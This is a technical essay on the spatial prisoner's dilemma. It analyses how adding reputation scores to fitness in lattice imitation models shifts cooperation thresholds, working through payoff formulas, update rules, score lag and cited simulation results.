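# Reputation-weighted fitness in the spatial prisoner's dilemma: when it reverses defection

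## The game, the lattice and the reputation score

The spatial prisoner's dilemma models how cooperation lasts or collapses among players who would each do better by not cooperating. The players sit on a grid or network, play a simple game with their neighbours, and occasionally copy a neighbour who is doing better. The model belongs to evolutionary game theory, in which success makes a behaviour more common through reproduction or imitation. In the basic model, success means payoff, the amount a player earns from its games in one round. Some newer models also count reputation towards success, so neighbours are more likely to copy a player with a good reputation than they would be based on its payoff alone.

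Cooperators often do far better in these newer models, but it is less clear how much that explains. If cooperating earns a good reputation, and a good reputation counts as success, the modeller may have rewarded cooperation by another route. Judging this requires knowing how well cooperators do on a grid without reputation.

### Two forms of the game

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* (Doebeli and Hauert, 2005) sets out a version for biologists in which a cooperator incurs a cost to give the other player a larger benefit, while a defector does neither. Defecting avoids the cost whatever the other player does, so a player who cares only about its own payoff defects. Two such players get nothing, though both would have gained by cooperating.

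Only the ratio of benefit to cost matters here, so Hauert and Szabó (2005), in *Game theory and physics*, rescale the payoffs to 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. This leaves one parameter, r, the cost divided by the net benefit (benefit minus cost). When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 1 + r and the cooperator gets −r. If the benefit is 6 and the cost is 1, r is 0.2.

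Much of the literature uses an even simpler game, the weak prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators again get 1 each, a defector gets b from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are 0. The temptation b lies between 1 and 2.

| Form | Player's move | Payoff against a cooperator | Payoff against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form with r | Cooperate | 1 | −r |
| Form with r | Defect | 1 + r | 0 |
| Weak form | Cooperate | 1 | 0 |
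| Weak form | Defect | b | 0 |

In the simplified, weak form of the game, a cooperator who meets a defector gets 0, the same as it would have got by defecting. That puts the game on the border with the snowdrift game, in which cooperating is the better reply to a defector. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024), in *Part III. Spatial interactions on a grid*, warn that the simplification restricts the game rather than just rescaling it. On a lattice the restriction seems to matter little. According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review of the field, Martin Nowak and Robert May found the same qualitative behaviour when they made the exploited cooperator's payoff slightly negative. But b − 1 and r are not interchangeable, because although both measure what a defector gains by exploiting a cooperator, r also measures a loss to the cooperator.

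### Why defectors take over a well-mixed population

In a well-mixed population any two players are equally likely to meet. Let x be the share of cooperators. In the form with r, a cooperator then earns on average f_C = x − r(1 − x), and a defector earns f_D = (1 + r)x. The replicator equation says that a behaviour grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff:

dx/dt = x(f_C − average) = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D) = −r·x(1 − x)

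The difference f_C − f_D equals −r for every x. The share of cooperators therefore falls in any mixed population, and the only stable equilibrium is x = 0. The average payoff in this form of the game is x, so it falls from 1 to 0 as defection spreads, even though defectors always earn more than cooperators.

Defection takes over even when almost everyone cooperates at the start. Cameron and Cintrón-Arias (2012), in *Prisoner's Dilemma on real social networks*, solved the equation for a benefit of 1.8, a cost of 0.3 and a population that began with 95% cooperators. By time 25 the cooperators had almost disappeared. In the weak form of the game, the equation becomes dx/dt = −(b − 1)x²(1 − x). Cooperators still fall toward zero, but the decline slows near the end because defectors have few cooperators left to exploit.

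Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010) note in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* that an update can represent learning as well as birth and death. In the learning interpretation, a player looks for a teacher, is more likely to choose a successful one, and imitates it. The models with reputation mostly use this interpretation, since it is easier to see why people would imitate someone they admire than why admiration would produce offspring.

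### The lattice and the imitation rule

Each player occupies one cell of a square lattice and plays with its four nearest neighbours. Modellers usually join opposite edges of the grid so that no player sits on a border. Each player either cooperates with all four neighbours or defects against all four, and has no memory. A player's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from the four games.

Behaviour then spreads by the imitation rule. The computer draws a player at random, and then one of that player's neighbours. If the player's payoff is U_x and the neighbour's is U_y, the player takes over the neighbour's behaviour with probability

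W = 1 / (1 + exp[(U_x − U_y)/K])

On a grid of N players, N such draws make up one Monte Carlo step, the usual unit of time, so each player gets an average of one chance to change per step. When the noise, K, is near zero, a player almost always copies a neighbour who earned more and almost never copies one who earned less. When K is very large, the player copies with a probability of about one half, whatever the neighbour earned. Szabó and Tőke brought this rule to the lattice in 1998 in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, and most of the reputation models have kept it.

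In the weak game with b = 1.05 and K = 0.5, a cooperator on a straight front between cooperators and defectors has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3. The defector facing it has one cooperating neighbour and earns 1.05. If the computer draws this defector and that cooperator, the defector becomes a cooperator with probability 1/(1 + exp((1.05 − 3)/0.5)) = 1/(1 + exp(−3.9)) ≈ 1/1.02, or about 98%.

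A lone defector surrounded by cooperators earns 4 × 1.05 = 4.2, while each of its neighbours earns 3. A neighbour that compares itself with this defector copies it with probability 92%. If it does, the two defectors are now neighbours and each earns only 3.15, so the next cooperator to compare itself with one of them copies it with probability 57%. Defectors earn less as they spread because they replace the cooperators they exploit, while cooperators gain partners by spreading.

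This is network reciprocity, in which cooperators have an advantage because clustering makes them meet one another more often. A cluster is a connected group of players with the same behaviour. According to Doebeli and Hauert, every mechanism that lets cooperation survive in this game relies on the same principle, that cooperators must receive cooperative acts more often than the population average would predict. A lattice achieves this without players having to recognise one another.

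### What space does without reputation

Nowak and May started the subject in 1992 with a stricter rule than the noisy one above. Each player played the weak game with itself and its eight neighbours, including the diagonal ones. Then all players at once switched to the behaviour of the highest scorer among themselves and their neighbours. After the random starting arrangement, chance affects only how ties are broken. Izquierdo and colleagues report that at b = 1.85, clusters of cooperators and defectors keep expanding, colliding and breaking up, and the share of cooperators hovers around 0.318 from most starting arrangements, whereas it would have gone to zero in a well-mixed population.

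Payoffs on such a grid are whole multiples of 1 or of b, so the outcome changes only when b crosses certain fractions. *Evolutionary games on graphs* works through these fractions for eight neighbours without self-play. A lone defector scores 8b, and all its neighbours copy it, forming a 3 × 3 block. The highest-scoring defectors in the block are at the corners and score 5b, while a cooperator diagonally outside a corner scores 7. If b is below 7/5, the block therefore shrinks back to one defector, and the cycle repeats. Along a straight front, a cooperator scores 5 and a defector 3b, so the cooperators advance if b is below 5/3. Between 8/5 and 5/3, defectors also advance elsewhere, and the two kinds of invasion reach a balance that hardly depends on the initial arrangement.

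When b exceeds 5/3, straight fronts of cooperators stop advancing, but cooperators can still hold their ground. A rectangular block at least three players wide and three long resists invasion up to b = 8/3. *Topological traps in evolutionary games* (2026) starts from this old result and searches for the cluster shapes that keep cooperation alive at the highest temptations. However, when cooperators are few at the start, a random arrangement seldom contains such a block.

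Little of this survives a noisier update rule on the square lattice with four neighbours. *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, by Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki, maps the temptation at which cooperators vanish for many levels of noise, K. This threshold peaks at about K = 0.32 and falls towards 1 when the noise is very small or very large, so moderate noise helps cooperators and more of it hurts them. In the fuller diagram in *Phase diagram and criticality of the two-dimensional prisoner's dilemma model*, by Santos, Ferreira and Figueiredo (2017), the threshold stays below about 1.1 even at its peak, and at K = 1 it is 1.0354.

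For the form with r, Hauert and Szabó found that cooperators die out once r exceeds 0.0211 when K = 0.1. To survive, cooperators therefore need the benefit of a cooperative act to be at least about 48 times its cost.

Santos and colleagues also looked for the opposite threshold, below which defectors die out. This threshold is b = 0.9765 at K = 1 and b = 0.9977 at K = 10. Both values are below 1, where defecting against a cooperator no longer gives a higher payoff than cooperating and the game is no longer a dilemma. On this lattice, payoff and clustering can keep some cooperators alive in a real dilemma, but they do not eliminate defectors. A reputation model that eliminates defectors at b = 1.2 or 1.5 therefore achieves what network reciprocity alone does not under the same imitation rule.

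The thresholds depend strongly on the set-up, and the largest shift comes from letting players also play against themselves, as in Nowak and May's model. Each cooperator then collects an extra 1 per round, while each defector gets nothing extra. Santos and colleagues ran both versions at K = 1. With self-play, cooperators last until b = 1.6305, and defectors die out below 1.3110. The range of b above 1 in which cooperators survive is about eighteen times as wide as without self-play. Any comparison between a reputation model and a baseline therefore depends on whether the baseline includes self-play. Szabó and Tőke included it, so their threshold of 1.8472 at K = 0.1 does not measure the effect of four neighbours alone.

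| Source | Setting | Cooperators vanish above |
|---|---|---|
| Hauert and Szabó | Four neighbours, K = 0.1 | r = 0.0211 |
| Santos and colleagues | Four neighbours, K = 1 | b = 1.0354 |
| Santos and colleagues | Four neighbours and self-play, K = 1 | b = 1.6305 |
| Szabó and Tőke | Four neighbours and self-play, K = 0.1 | b = 1.8472 |

The copying rule matters nearly as much. In *Effects of space in 2×2 games*, Hauert (2002) let players copy their best-scoring neighbour without error and found that the corner of a small cooperator cluster can grow on a four-neighbour grid when r < 1/3, meaning the benefit is more than four times the cost. For eight neighbours, the rough survival limit in Hauert's (2003) tutorial, *2×2 games*, is also r < 1/3. In the same game on the same grid, cooperators therefore need a benefit of 4 times the cost under errorless copying and 48 times under noisy imitation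 with K = 0.1. When Hauert's players chose whom to copy in proportion to payoff, cooperators could hardly persist in the prisoner's dilemma.

Cooperators sometimes fare better under random updating. Cameron and Cintrón-Arias used a "death–birth" rule, in which a randomly chosen player drops its behaviour and copies a neighbour's, with probability proportional to that neighbour's fitness. In theory, selection under this rule can favour cooperation when the ratio of benefit to cost exceeds the average number of neighbours. They tested a ratio of 6 with 1,000 players who had four neighbours each. After a million updates, the median share of cooperators was 79% on a regular network and 66% on a random one.

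The structure of the network also affects whether cooperators survive. Szabó and colleagues found that with vanishing noise, cooperators survive up to b = 3/2 on the kagome lattice, where each player again has four neighbours but overlapping triangles run through the whole grid. In the same limit, cooperators do not survive on the plain square lattice, which has no triangles. A square lattice with eight neighbours behaves like the kagome lattice, so a reputation study that uses eight neighbours starts with conditions more favourable to cooperation than one that uses four, even before reputation is added.

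Where cooperators survive, their numbers usually fall before they rise. A run typically starts with cooperators and defectors scattered at random, so the first few steps are much like those in a well-mixed population, and most cooperators have defectors next to them and soon switch. The remaining cooperators are those that happened to sit in compact groups, which then grow. In the simulations of *Social hierarchy promotes the cooperation prevalence* (2020), the number of contacts between cooperators and defectors drops sharply at first as cooperators disappear, then rises as clusters form and expand. In some cases it falls again when small clusters merge into large ones with less boundary. *Heterogeneous noise enhances spatial reciprocity* (2014), which gives players different noise levels, has the same dip at b = 1.08, and the settings in which the fall stopped sooner ended with more cooperators.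 Anything that helps cooperators through the first steps may therefore have a large effect on their final number, even if it does little afterwards.

### Adding reputation

A reputation score is a bounded number attached to a player, which rises when the player cooperates and falls when it defects. Fitness is the quantity that decides whose behaviour spreads. In all the models so far, fitness depended on payoff alone. The reputation models combine payoff and reputation in one of two ways:

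weighted-sum fitness = (1 − w) × payoff + w × scaled reputation

product fitness = payoff × reputation

The reputation weight w runs from 0, where only payoff counts, to 1, where only reputation counts. Different papers call it theta, beta or one minus delta. Either kind of fitness can replace U in the imitation rule without other changes to the model. In these formulas reputation affects whom players copy, whereas in indirect reciprocity it affects whom they help, because players help those with a record of helping others.

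### What "extinct" means

A player that only imitates can switch only to a behaviour that a neighbour shows, so defection cannot return once the last defector has switched. The same holds for cooperation. The imitation models therefore have two states that the population can enter but not leave, all cooperators and all defectors. Physicists call these absorbing states. Defectors "die out" when the population reaches the all-cooperator state.

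In a simulation, cooperators can die out by chance. Near the threshold, those that remain live in a few small clusters that drift, split, merge and sometimes vanish. On a small grid, all of the clusters can vanish at a temptation that cooperators would have survived on a larger one. Hauert and Szabó enlarged their grid from 400 to 1,000 players a side near the threshold for this reason. Santos and colleagues discarded the first 100,000 Monte Carlo steps and averaged over up to 100,000 more. Short runs tend to overstate the share of the rarer behaviour instead, as Hauert acknowledges in his 2002 survey, which used grids of 51 by 51 and measured after 24 generations.

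Many models also include mutation. As Nowak and colleagues define it, an updating player imitates with probability 1 − u and otherwise picks one of the two behaviours at random. If 10,000 players all cooperate and u is 0.01, about 50 of them become defectors in a single Monte Carlo step. Neither uniform state is absorbing under mutation, so the question is which behaviour is more common on average over a long time. The same is true of Q-learning models, in which players learn from their own rewards, whenever the players keep exploring by occasionally trying a random move. Studies of this kind can report that defectors are rare, but not that they are extinct.

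The same caution applies to cooperators who survive in small numbers. *Evolutionary games on graphs* includes the case of a well-mixed population in which players choose the behaviour with the higher payoff, with some error, instead of imitating others. This population has no clustering or reputation, yet cooperators persist as long as players make errors, and their share rises from zero towards one half as the error increases.

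## How the reputation term changes the incentives

In the basic lattice game, a cooperator can be fitter than a neighbouring defector only if it has enough cooperators around it. Weighted-sum fitness gives the cooperator a second advantage, its reputation score. The definitions determine how large this advantage is and when it is enough to make the cooperator fitter without clustering. The thresholds here were calculated by hand from those definitions, not obtained from simulations.

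### The payoff value of a full reputation

A player with payoff P and scaled reputation S has fitness (1 − w)P + wS. The imitation rule looks only at the difference between two players' fitness, so dividing both by 1 − w does not change which of them is ahead:

fitness / (1 − w) = P + [w/(1 − w)] × S

If S runs from 0 to M, a player with the best possible score is ahead of a player with the worst by as much as if it had earned an extra payoff of

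B = w/(1 − w) × M

B is the payoff value of a full reputation. A player halfway up the scale has half of it.

The modeller chooses the range M, which matters as much as w. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, rescale a reputation score of 0 to 100 to run from 0 to 4b, because 4b is the most a player can earn per round in their weak game with four neighbours. Their B is therefore 4b × w/(1 − w). *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* (2026) gets the same B by scaling both payoff and reputation to run from 0 to 1. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods game with tolerant punishment*, divide a score of 0 to 20 by 20 and leave the payoff unchanged, so their B is w/(1 − w). For b = 1.5 and the same reputation weight, w = 0.5, B is 6 under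 the first two definitions and 1 under the third.

Raising w also makes imitation noisier with respect to payoffs. Dividing fitness by 1 − w means dividing the K in the imitation rule by it too, so a payoff difference has the same effect as in a model without reputation and with noise K/(1 − w). For K = 0.5, this effective noise is 1 at w = 0.5 and 5 at w = 0.9. On the square lattice, noise above about 0.3 already makes it harder for cooperators to survive by clustering. A larger reputation weight therefore increases the fitness cooperators gain from their scores but weakens the influence of payoff differences, on which network reciprocity depends.

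When fitness is the product of reputation and payoff, B is not fixed, because a higher reputation raises fitness more for players who earn more and lowers it for players whose payoff is negative.

### Three comparisons in the weak game

Suppose first that scores have settled, so that every cooperator has the best score and every defector the worst. Let b be 1.5.

In a well-mixed population where each player plays four games and a share x of the others cooperate, a cooperator earns 4x on average and a defector earns 4bx. The defector's lead, 4(b − 1)x, is largest when nearly everyone cooperates. Cooperators are therefore fitter at every value of x if B exceeds 4(b − 1), which is 2 when b = 1.5.

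A lone defector among cooperators earns 4b = 6. Each of its neighbours has three cooperating neighbours left and earns 3. The neighbours are fitter than the defector if B exceeds 4b − 3 = 3.

A lone cooperator among defectors earns nothing, while each neighboring defector earns b = 1.5 from it. The cooperator is fitter than its neighbors if B exceeds b.

| Situation | B must exceed | At b = 1.5 | w, reputation scaled to 4b | w, reputation scaled to 1 |
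|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed, every mix | 4(b − 1) | 2 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Lone defector less fit than its neighbours | 4b − 3 | 3 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| Lone cooperator fitter than its neighbours | b | 1.5 | 1/5 | 3/5 |

When reputation is scaled to 4b, the weights required are low. A lone cooperator needs w above 1/5, whatever the temptation, because b cancels. At w = 1/2, B equals 4b, the most that any defector can earn, so a defector with the worst score cannot be fitter than a cooperator with the best one, wherever the two are placed. Above that weight, if scores keep up with behaviour, we can learn little about clusters from simulations of imitating players. Li, Zhu and colleagues run many of their simulations at w = 0.6 and b = 1.6, where B is 9.6. However, their players learn instead of imitating, so they face a different condition, which depends on the few points that a single move adds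 to the score.

In the well-mixed case, the bonus also changes the type of game. Spread over four games, B adds B/4 to a cooperator's payoff in each. Against a defector, a cooperator now gets B/4, while another defector would get 0. Any positive B therefore makes cooperation the better reply to defection. The weak game was already on the border with the snowdrift game, so even the smallest settled bonus turns it into a snowdrift game. Cooperators then cannot die out in a large well-mixed population, and their share settles at B/[4(b − 1)], which is one half when B = 1. Once B passes 2, cooperation is the better reply to both strategies and no dilemma remains.

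In the version of the game with a real cost, unlike the weak game, a cooperator loses the same amount in every interaction, whoever its partner is. In a well-mixed population, a bonus slightly too small to offset that loss therefore has no effect, while a slightly larger one produces full cooperation. A reputation model built on the weak game will tend to produce coexistence between cooperators and defectors at small w even if its lattice has no effect.

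### One act of copying

The thresholds for the lone defector and the lone cooperator describe a single comparison between two players. They indicate which player is likely to copy the other next, but not which behaviour will eventually dominate the grid.

When B = 2.5, between the two thresholds, a lone cooperator is fitter than the defectors around it (2.5 against 1.5), and a lone defector is fitter than the cooperators around it (6 against 5.5). Each behaviour can spread when it is alone, so these comparisons favour neither.

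If a neighbour copies the lone defector, and the new defector's score has already fallen to the worst value, each of the two earns 3b = 4.5, while the cooperators around them have 3 + 2.5 = 5.5. The pair is less fit than its surroundings and will probably shrink back to one defector, which is again fitter than its neighbours. A defector in this range alternates between one site and two, and spreads further or disappears only through an unlikely copy. Removing the last isolated defectors therefore takes roughly B > 3, but a much smaller bonus is enough to keep them from taking over a cluster.

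Noise weakens these effects. At w = 0.5 and K = 0.5, a cooperator that compares itself with a settled lone defector copies it about 5% of the time. At the exact threshold, whichever of the two makes the comparison copies the other with probability one half.

### What space contributes

Predicting the final outcome requires the probability that a behaviour takes over the whole population. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006) calculated this probability in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* for networks in which every player has k neighbours. They start with one cooperator placed at random among N − 1 defectors. If payoffs had no influence, cooperation would take over with probability 1/N, so selection favours cooperation if the actual probability is higher than 1/N.

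Their game is the one with a real cost, which a cooperator pays once for each neighbour. Selection is weak, meaning that payoff makes up only a small part of fitness and the rest is the same for everyone. Under death–birth updating, in which the neighbours of a vacant site compete to fill it, selection favours cooperation if

benefit / cost > k

Suppose a cooperator and a defector compete to fill a vacant site next to both of them. The site affects their benefits equally, so any difference in benefits comes from their other k − 1 neighbours. Copying between neighbours creates patches of like behaviour, and Ohtsuki and colleagues calculate that under weak selection the cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperator among those neighbours than the defector has. The cooperator therefore receives one extra benefit but bears k costs that the defector does not, so it has the higher average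 payoff if one benefit exceeds k costs.

A settled reputation is easy to add. If every cooperator has B and every defector has nothing, B works like a refund of B/k on each act of cooperation. The cost falls from cost to cost − B/k while the benefit stays the same, and the rule becomes

B > k × cost − benefit

With a benefit of 3, a cost of 1 and four neighbours, a cooperator pays a total cost of 4. On the lattice, it gets 3 back from one extra cooperating neighbour, so B, the reputation term, must exceed the remaining 1. In a well-mixed population there is no extra cooperating neighbour, so B must exceed 4. Cooperators therefore need both clustering and reputation to win when B = 2, but would win without clustering when B = 5.

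Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization of institutional incentives for cooperation in structured populations*, derive the same condition for an institution that rewards cooperators in every game. Under death–birth updating, the reward must exceed cost − benefit/k, here 1/4 per game, or 1 over four games. They point out that a reward larger than the cost turns the prisoner's dilemma into a "harmony game", in which cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does. The condition is the same whether the reward comes from an institution or from the modeller's definition of fitness.

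### The copying rule decides how much space is worth

The figure of 1 depends on death–birth updating, which most of the reputation simulations do not use. Under the usual imitation rule, a player compares itself with one random neighbour. *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) calls this pairwise comparison and places it in a family of rules that differ in how many neighbours a player looks at and how much weight it gives to its own success. The paper's formula gives the ratio of benefit to cost that cooperation needs under each rule. Combined with the refund argument, it also gives the value of B needed when the benefit is 3 and the cost is 1, in a large population where each player has four neighbours.

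| Whom the updating player considers | Benefit/cost needed without reputation | B needed at benefit 3, cost 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All four neighbours, not itself (death–birth) | 4 | 1 |
| Itself and all four neighbours | 6 | 2 |
| Itself and three random neighbours | 7 | 2.3 |
| Itself and two random neighbours | 10 | 2.8 |
| Itself and one random neighbour (pairwise comparison) | No ratio is enough | 4 |

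Spatial structure does not help cooperators under pairwise comparison and weak selection. A cooperator at the edge of a patch has one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector it faces, but the defector has that cooperator as a neighbour. Both therefore receive the same benefits on average, while only the cooperator gives up some of its payoff to help its neighbours.

A similar result holds for birth–death updating, where a fit player reproduces first and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour. *Evolutionary Games on Isothermal Graphs* (2019) finds that the condition for success under this rule is the same as in a well-mixed population, and attributes this to the fact that helping a neighbour raises the chance that the neighbour's offspring will replace the helper.

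Selection in the lattice simulations is not weak, and clustering does help cooperators there, but only a little in pairwise games. Hauert and Szabó found that without reputation cooperators survive at K = 0.1 only if the benefit is at least about 48 times the cost. If the benefit is 3, the refund has to bring the cost down from 1 to about 0.06, which takes a B of about 3.75. At that noise level, spatial structure therefore lowers the required B by only about a quarter of a unit, from 4. This estimate is rough because their threshold marks the survival of some cooperators, not a takeover, and because a reputation weight changes the effective noise. Still, it suggests that when a reputation model with pairwise comparison produces widespread cooperation in a costly game, the bonus accounts for nearly all of it.

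The contrast between update rules is even larger in the weak game. The supplement by Ohtsuki and colleagues gives conditions for any game with two behaviours, so they also apply to the weak game with a reputation bonus B. With four neighbours and death–birth updating, a lone cooperator is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant if 12B > 13b − 25, and a lone defector is less likely to if 12B > 23b − 35. At b = 1.5 both conditions hold with B = 0, so cooperation doesn't need reputation. But with noisy pairwise comparison on the square lattice, cooperators vanish when the temptation b exceeds about 1.1. Researchers who change the copying rule and add reputation at the same time could easily attribute a change in cooperation to the wrong one.

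Spatial structure can make more difference in games with larger groups. In the public goods game, each cooperator contributes 1 to a common pot, which is multiplied and shared equally among all members of the group. On a square lattice, each player belongs to five groups of five. With the same groups in a well-mixed population, cooperating lowers a player's total payoff by 5 minus the multiplier, so it raises the payoff only if the multiplier exceeds 5. A bonus of B = 1 lowers this threshold to 4. In lattice simulations, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Reputation-based synergy and discounting mechanism promotes cooperation*, report that cooperators appear above a multiplier of 3.74 when reputation has no effect. Zhang, Yao and colleagues find that they appear at 2.8 with w = 0.5, B = 1 and no punishment of defectors.

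| Multiplier at which cooperation appears | No reputation | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed (calculated) | 5 | 4 |
| Square lattice (simulated) | 3.74 | 2.8 |

The bonus lowers the threshold by 1 in the well-mixed population and by 0.94 on the lattice. Spatial structure lowers it by about 1.2 with or without the bonus. The two effects seem to add up, as one would expect if reputation were an extra payoff and had no particular effect on clusters. I would not rely on the second decimal, because the lattice figures come from separate studies and the reputation weight doubles the effective noise in one of them.

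### How far the rule reaches

The calculation by Ohtsuki and colleagues assumes a large population, weak selection and a network without loops, but a square lattice has many loops. They checked it with a million simulated runs for each setting, in populations of 100 and 500. The rule was accurate on lattices, somewhat less so on networks where a few players have very many neighbours, and more accurate in the larger population. In all cases, a benefit-to-cost ratio above k seemed necessary but not quite sufficient. The formula of Wang, Zhou and colleagues explains the effect of population size, because it gives a higher threshold for smaller populations. With four neighbours, death–birth updating and 100 players, the ratio has to exceed 4.26 instead of 4.

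A lone cooperator nearly always disappears, even when selection favours it. In a population of 500, its neutral chance of taking over is 0.2%, and selection raises that only slightly. Most lattice simulations begin with half the players cooperating, so these odds don't apply to them. *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* covers such cases by allowing any starting arrangement. With n cooperators among N players at the start, the neutral chance is n/N, and whether weak selection raises it depends on how cooperators and defectors are distributed among the players' neighbours and their neighbours' neighbours.

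Spreading when rare is different from taking over the population. Ohtsuki and colleagues cite an earlier model by van Baalen and Rand, with empty sites on the grid, in which a few cooperators can invade if the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeds k²/(k − 1), where k is the number of neighbours. With four neighbours, this threshold is 5.3, compared with 4 for the takeover rule. The two thresholds are not interchangeable, though the models also differ in other ways.

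On irregular networks, the refund argument has to account for how many neighbours each player has, because a player receives the reputation bonus once per round while the costs rise with the number of neighbours. If each act costs 1, a B of 4 covers all the costs of a player with four neighbours but less than a tenth of the costs of a player with fifty. How often players update their strategies also matters. *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* finds that the critical ratio on a large network is close to the average number of neighbours when everyone updates at the same rate, and that it falls when well-connected players update less often than their neighbours.

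### When the score lags behind behaviour

So far we have assumed that every defector has the worst reputation score. In the simulations, a score changes by only about one point per round, and a player that copies a neighbour's behaviour keeps its own score. A cooperator that becomes a defector therefore still has a good reputation at first.

Take w = 0.5 and b = 1.5, with reputation scaled to 4b, so that B = 6. A cooperator with a score of 100 begins to defect against four cooperating neighbours, and its score falls by 1 point per round. After t rounds its fitness is

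0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 6 × (100 − t)/100 = 6 − 0.03t

The defector's neighbours earn 3 and have full scores, so their fitness is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 4.5. The defector stays fitter than they are for 50 rounds, even though the weight here is 1/2 and a weight of 1/3 was enough to put it behind them with settled scores.

Over fifty rounds, the defector's neighbours have many chances to copy it. Each of the four neighbours updates about once per round and picks this defector a quarter of the time, so about one neighbour per round compares itself with the defector. At K = 0.5, the first to do so copies the defector with a probability of 95%. The new defector also has a full reputation score. Between players with equal scores, the reputation term cancels, leaving the original game with more noise and a temptation high enough for defectors to win.

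In general the delay is

rounds = (steps from best to worst score) × (defector's lead in payoff) / B

provided that B is larger than the lead. A score that runs from 0 to 20, as in the model by Zhang, Yao and colleagues, would cut the 50 rounds to 10 at the same B. Li, Zhu and colleagues let defectors with scores of 50 or more lose several points at a time. At 3 points per round, the 50 rounds become 17. The number of steps on the scale looks like a technical detail, but it sets how long a defector can live off its past.

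Without mutation, a cooperator deep inside a cluster has no defector to copy, so these changes of behaviour happen at the edges. On a straight edge, a cooperator that copies the defector opposite then has three cooperating neighbours to exploit and earns 4.5. The cooperator behind it earns 3, and those on either side earn 2. With B = 6, the new defector remains fitter than the cooperator behind it for 25 rounds and fitter than the two beside it for about 42, and during those rounds they are liable to copy it.

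The lag also works against defectors who reform. A defector on the front that switches to cooperation starts with a score of 0 and one cooperating neighbour, so it earns 1, while the defectors on either side of it now earn 3 each. It must cooperate steadily for 33 rounds before its score makes up the difference. A defector far from any cluster that tries cooperating alone is less fit than its neighbours for 25 rounds, and at K = 0.5 it switches back with a probability of 82% at its first comparison. The low threshold for the lone cooperator, w above 1/5, therefore helps only one that already has a good reputation, such as the last survivor of a cluster.

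Scores therefore reflect behaviour least accurately at the edge of a cluster, the only place where imitation can change a player's strategy. Established cooperators behind the front keep their full bonus, and a defector whose score has already fallen to the minimum will almost certainly switch if it compares itself with one of them. A cooperator that has only just turned defector has nearly the same score as the established cooperators, so the outcome depends mainly on payoff. At K = 0.5, the new defector in the dent would at first copy the cooperator behind it with a probability of only 18%. Straight fronts are safe enough, because a cooperator there earns 3 and a defector 1.5 even without reputation, but corners, gaps and thin strips are vulnerable.

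Snapshots from simulations fit this picture, with caveats. Zhu, Wang and colleagues colour each player by its behaviour and its group's average score. When the reputation effect is weak, defectors in high-scoring groups take over much of the original cooperator clusters, and when it is stronger, these defectors form bands. In their model, however, a group's good reputation raises the payoff of every member, including defectors, so the defectors' benefit from reputation is partly built into the game. Li, Zhu and colleagues find noticeable shares of both low-scoring cooperators and high-scoring defectors when every act changes a player's score by one point. Once defection lowers a high scorer's score by at least two points and cooperation raises a low scorer's by as much, most high scorers are cooperators and most low scorers are defectors. Their players also try random moves, which by itself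 weakens the link between score and behaviour.

The same delay weakens the bonus at the start of a run, when cooperators need it most. Li, Zhu and colleagues give everyone an initial score of 50, and Zhang, Yao and colleagues draw the initial scores at random. Either way, the average cooperator starts with no better a reputation than the average defector. If neither changes its behaviour, the gap between their scores widens by 2 points per round. With B = 6 and a 100-point scale, it takes 17 rounds for the gap to give cooperators the 2 units they need in a well-mixed population at b = 1.5. Most of the early losses have usually happened by then. Zhang, Yao and colleagues suggest a similar reason why defectors hold most sites on their lattices, and few clusters have formed, up to step 100.

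Under some scoring rules, a defector loses reputation most slowly when it has the most cooperators to exploit, which is also when defection earns the most. In *Performance appraisal promotes cooperation in spatial public goods games* (2026), Li, Li and colleagues let neighbours rate one another, and a defector loses points in proportion to the share of defectors in its neighbours' groups. A lone defector among cooperators is one of five in each of those groups, so it loses 0.2 points per round on a scale of 20 and needs 100 rounds to fall from top to bottom. A defector surrounded by other defectors needs 20 rounds. The ratings also cut a low scorer's share of the pot immediately, which partly offsets the slow loss of reputation.

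## Simulations that add reputation to payoff

A simulation captures the combined effects of lagging scores, noise and clusters, so it predicts the final outcome better than comparing two players by hand. But few simulations with imitating players test the weighted sum of payoff and reputation by itself. Most also include a fine, a reward or a second game, any of which can produce cooperation without the reputation term.

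### Reputations that someone has to pay for

Li and colleagues cite Zhu, Pan and He (2022) for their weighted sum. *Exposure-based Reputation Mechanism Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* adds a third type of player, the exposer, to the usual cooperators and defectors of the prisoner's dilemma. Exposers cooperate, but they also give up some payoff to make other players' conduct known. This raises the scores of the cooperators they praise, lowers the scores of the defectors they condemn, and changes the exposers' own scores.

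Depending on the parameters, the population ends up with only defectors, only exposers, exposers and ordinary cooperators, exposers and defectors, or all three. Defectors die out in two of these five outcomes. Ordinary cooperators survive only alongside exposers. They keep the payoff that exposers give up, but seem to depend on exposers for their survival. Most reputation models avoid this problem because updating the scores doesn't reduce anyone's payoff.

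Exposers can survive even when the temptation to defect or the cost of exposing is high. When payoff makes up a moderate share of fitness, the dominant behaviour depends on the temptation. A critical weight in this model would therefore hold for only one combination of temptation and exposure cost.

### A public goods game with and without fines

Zhang, Yao and colleagues provide a cleaner test, although they use a public goods game instead of a prisoner's dilemma. Their players occupy a 60 × 60 lattice. Initially, half of the players cooperate and scores are random values between 0 and 20. K is 0.5. Each run lasts 10,000 steps, and the results are averages over the last 500 steps of 20 runs.

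A defector pays a fine in every group whose average score is below a reputation threshold. The same threshold appears in the definition of fitness:

fitness = (1 − w) × payoff + w × (score − threshold)/20

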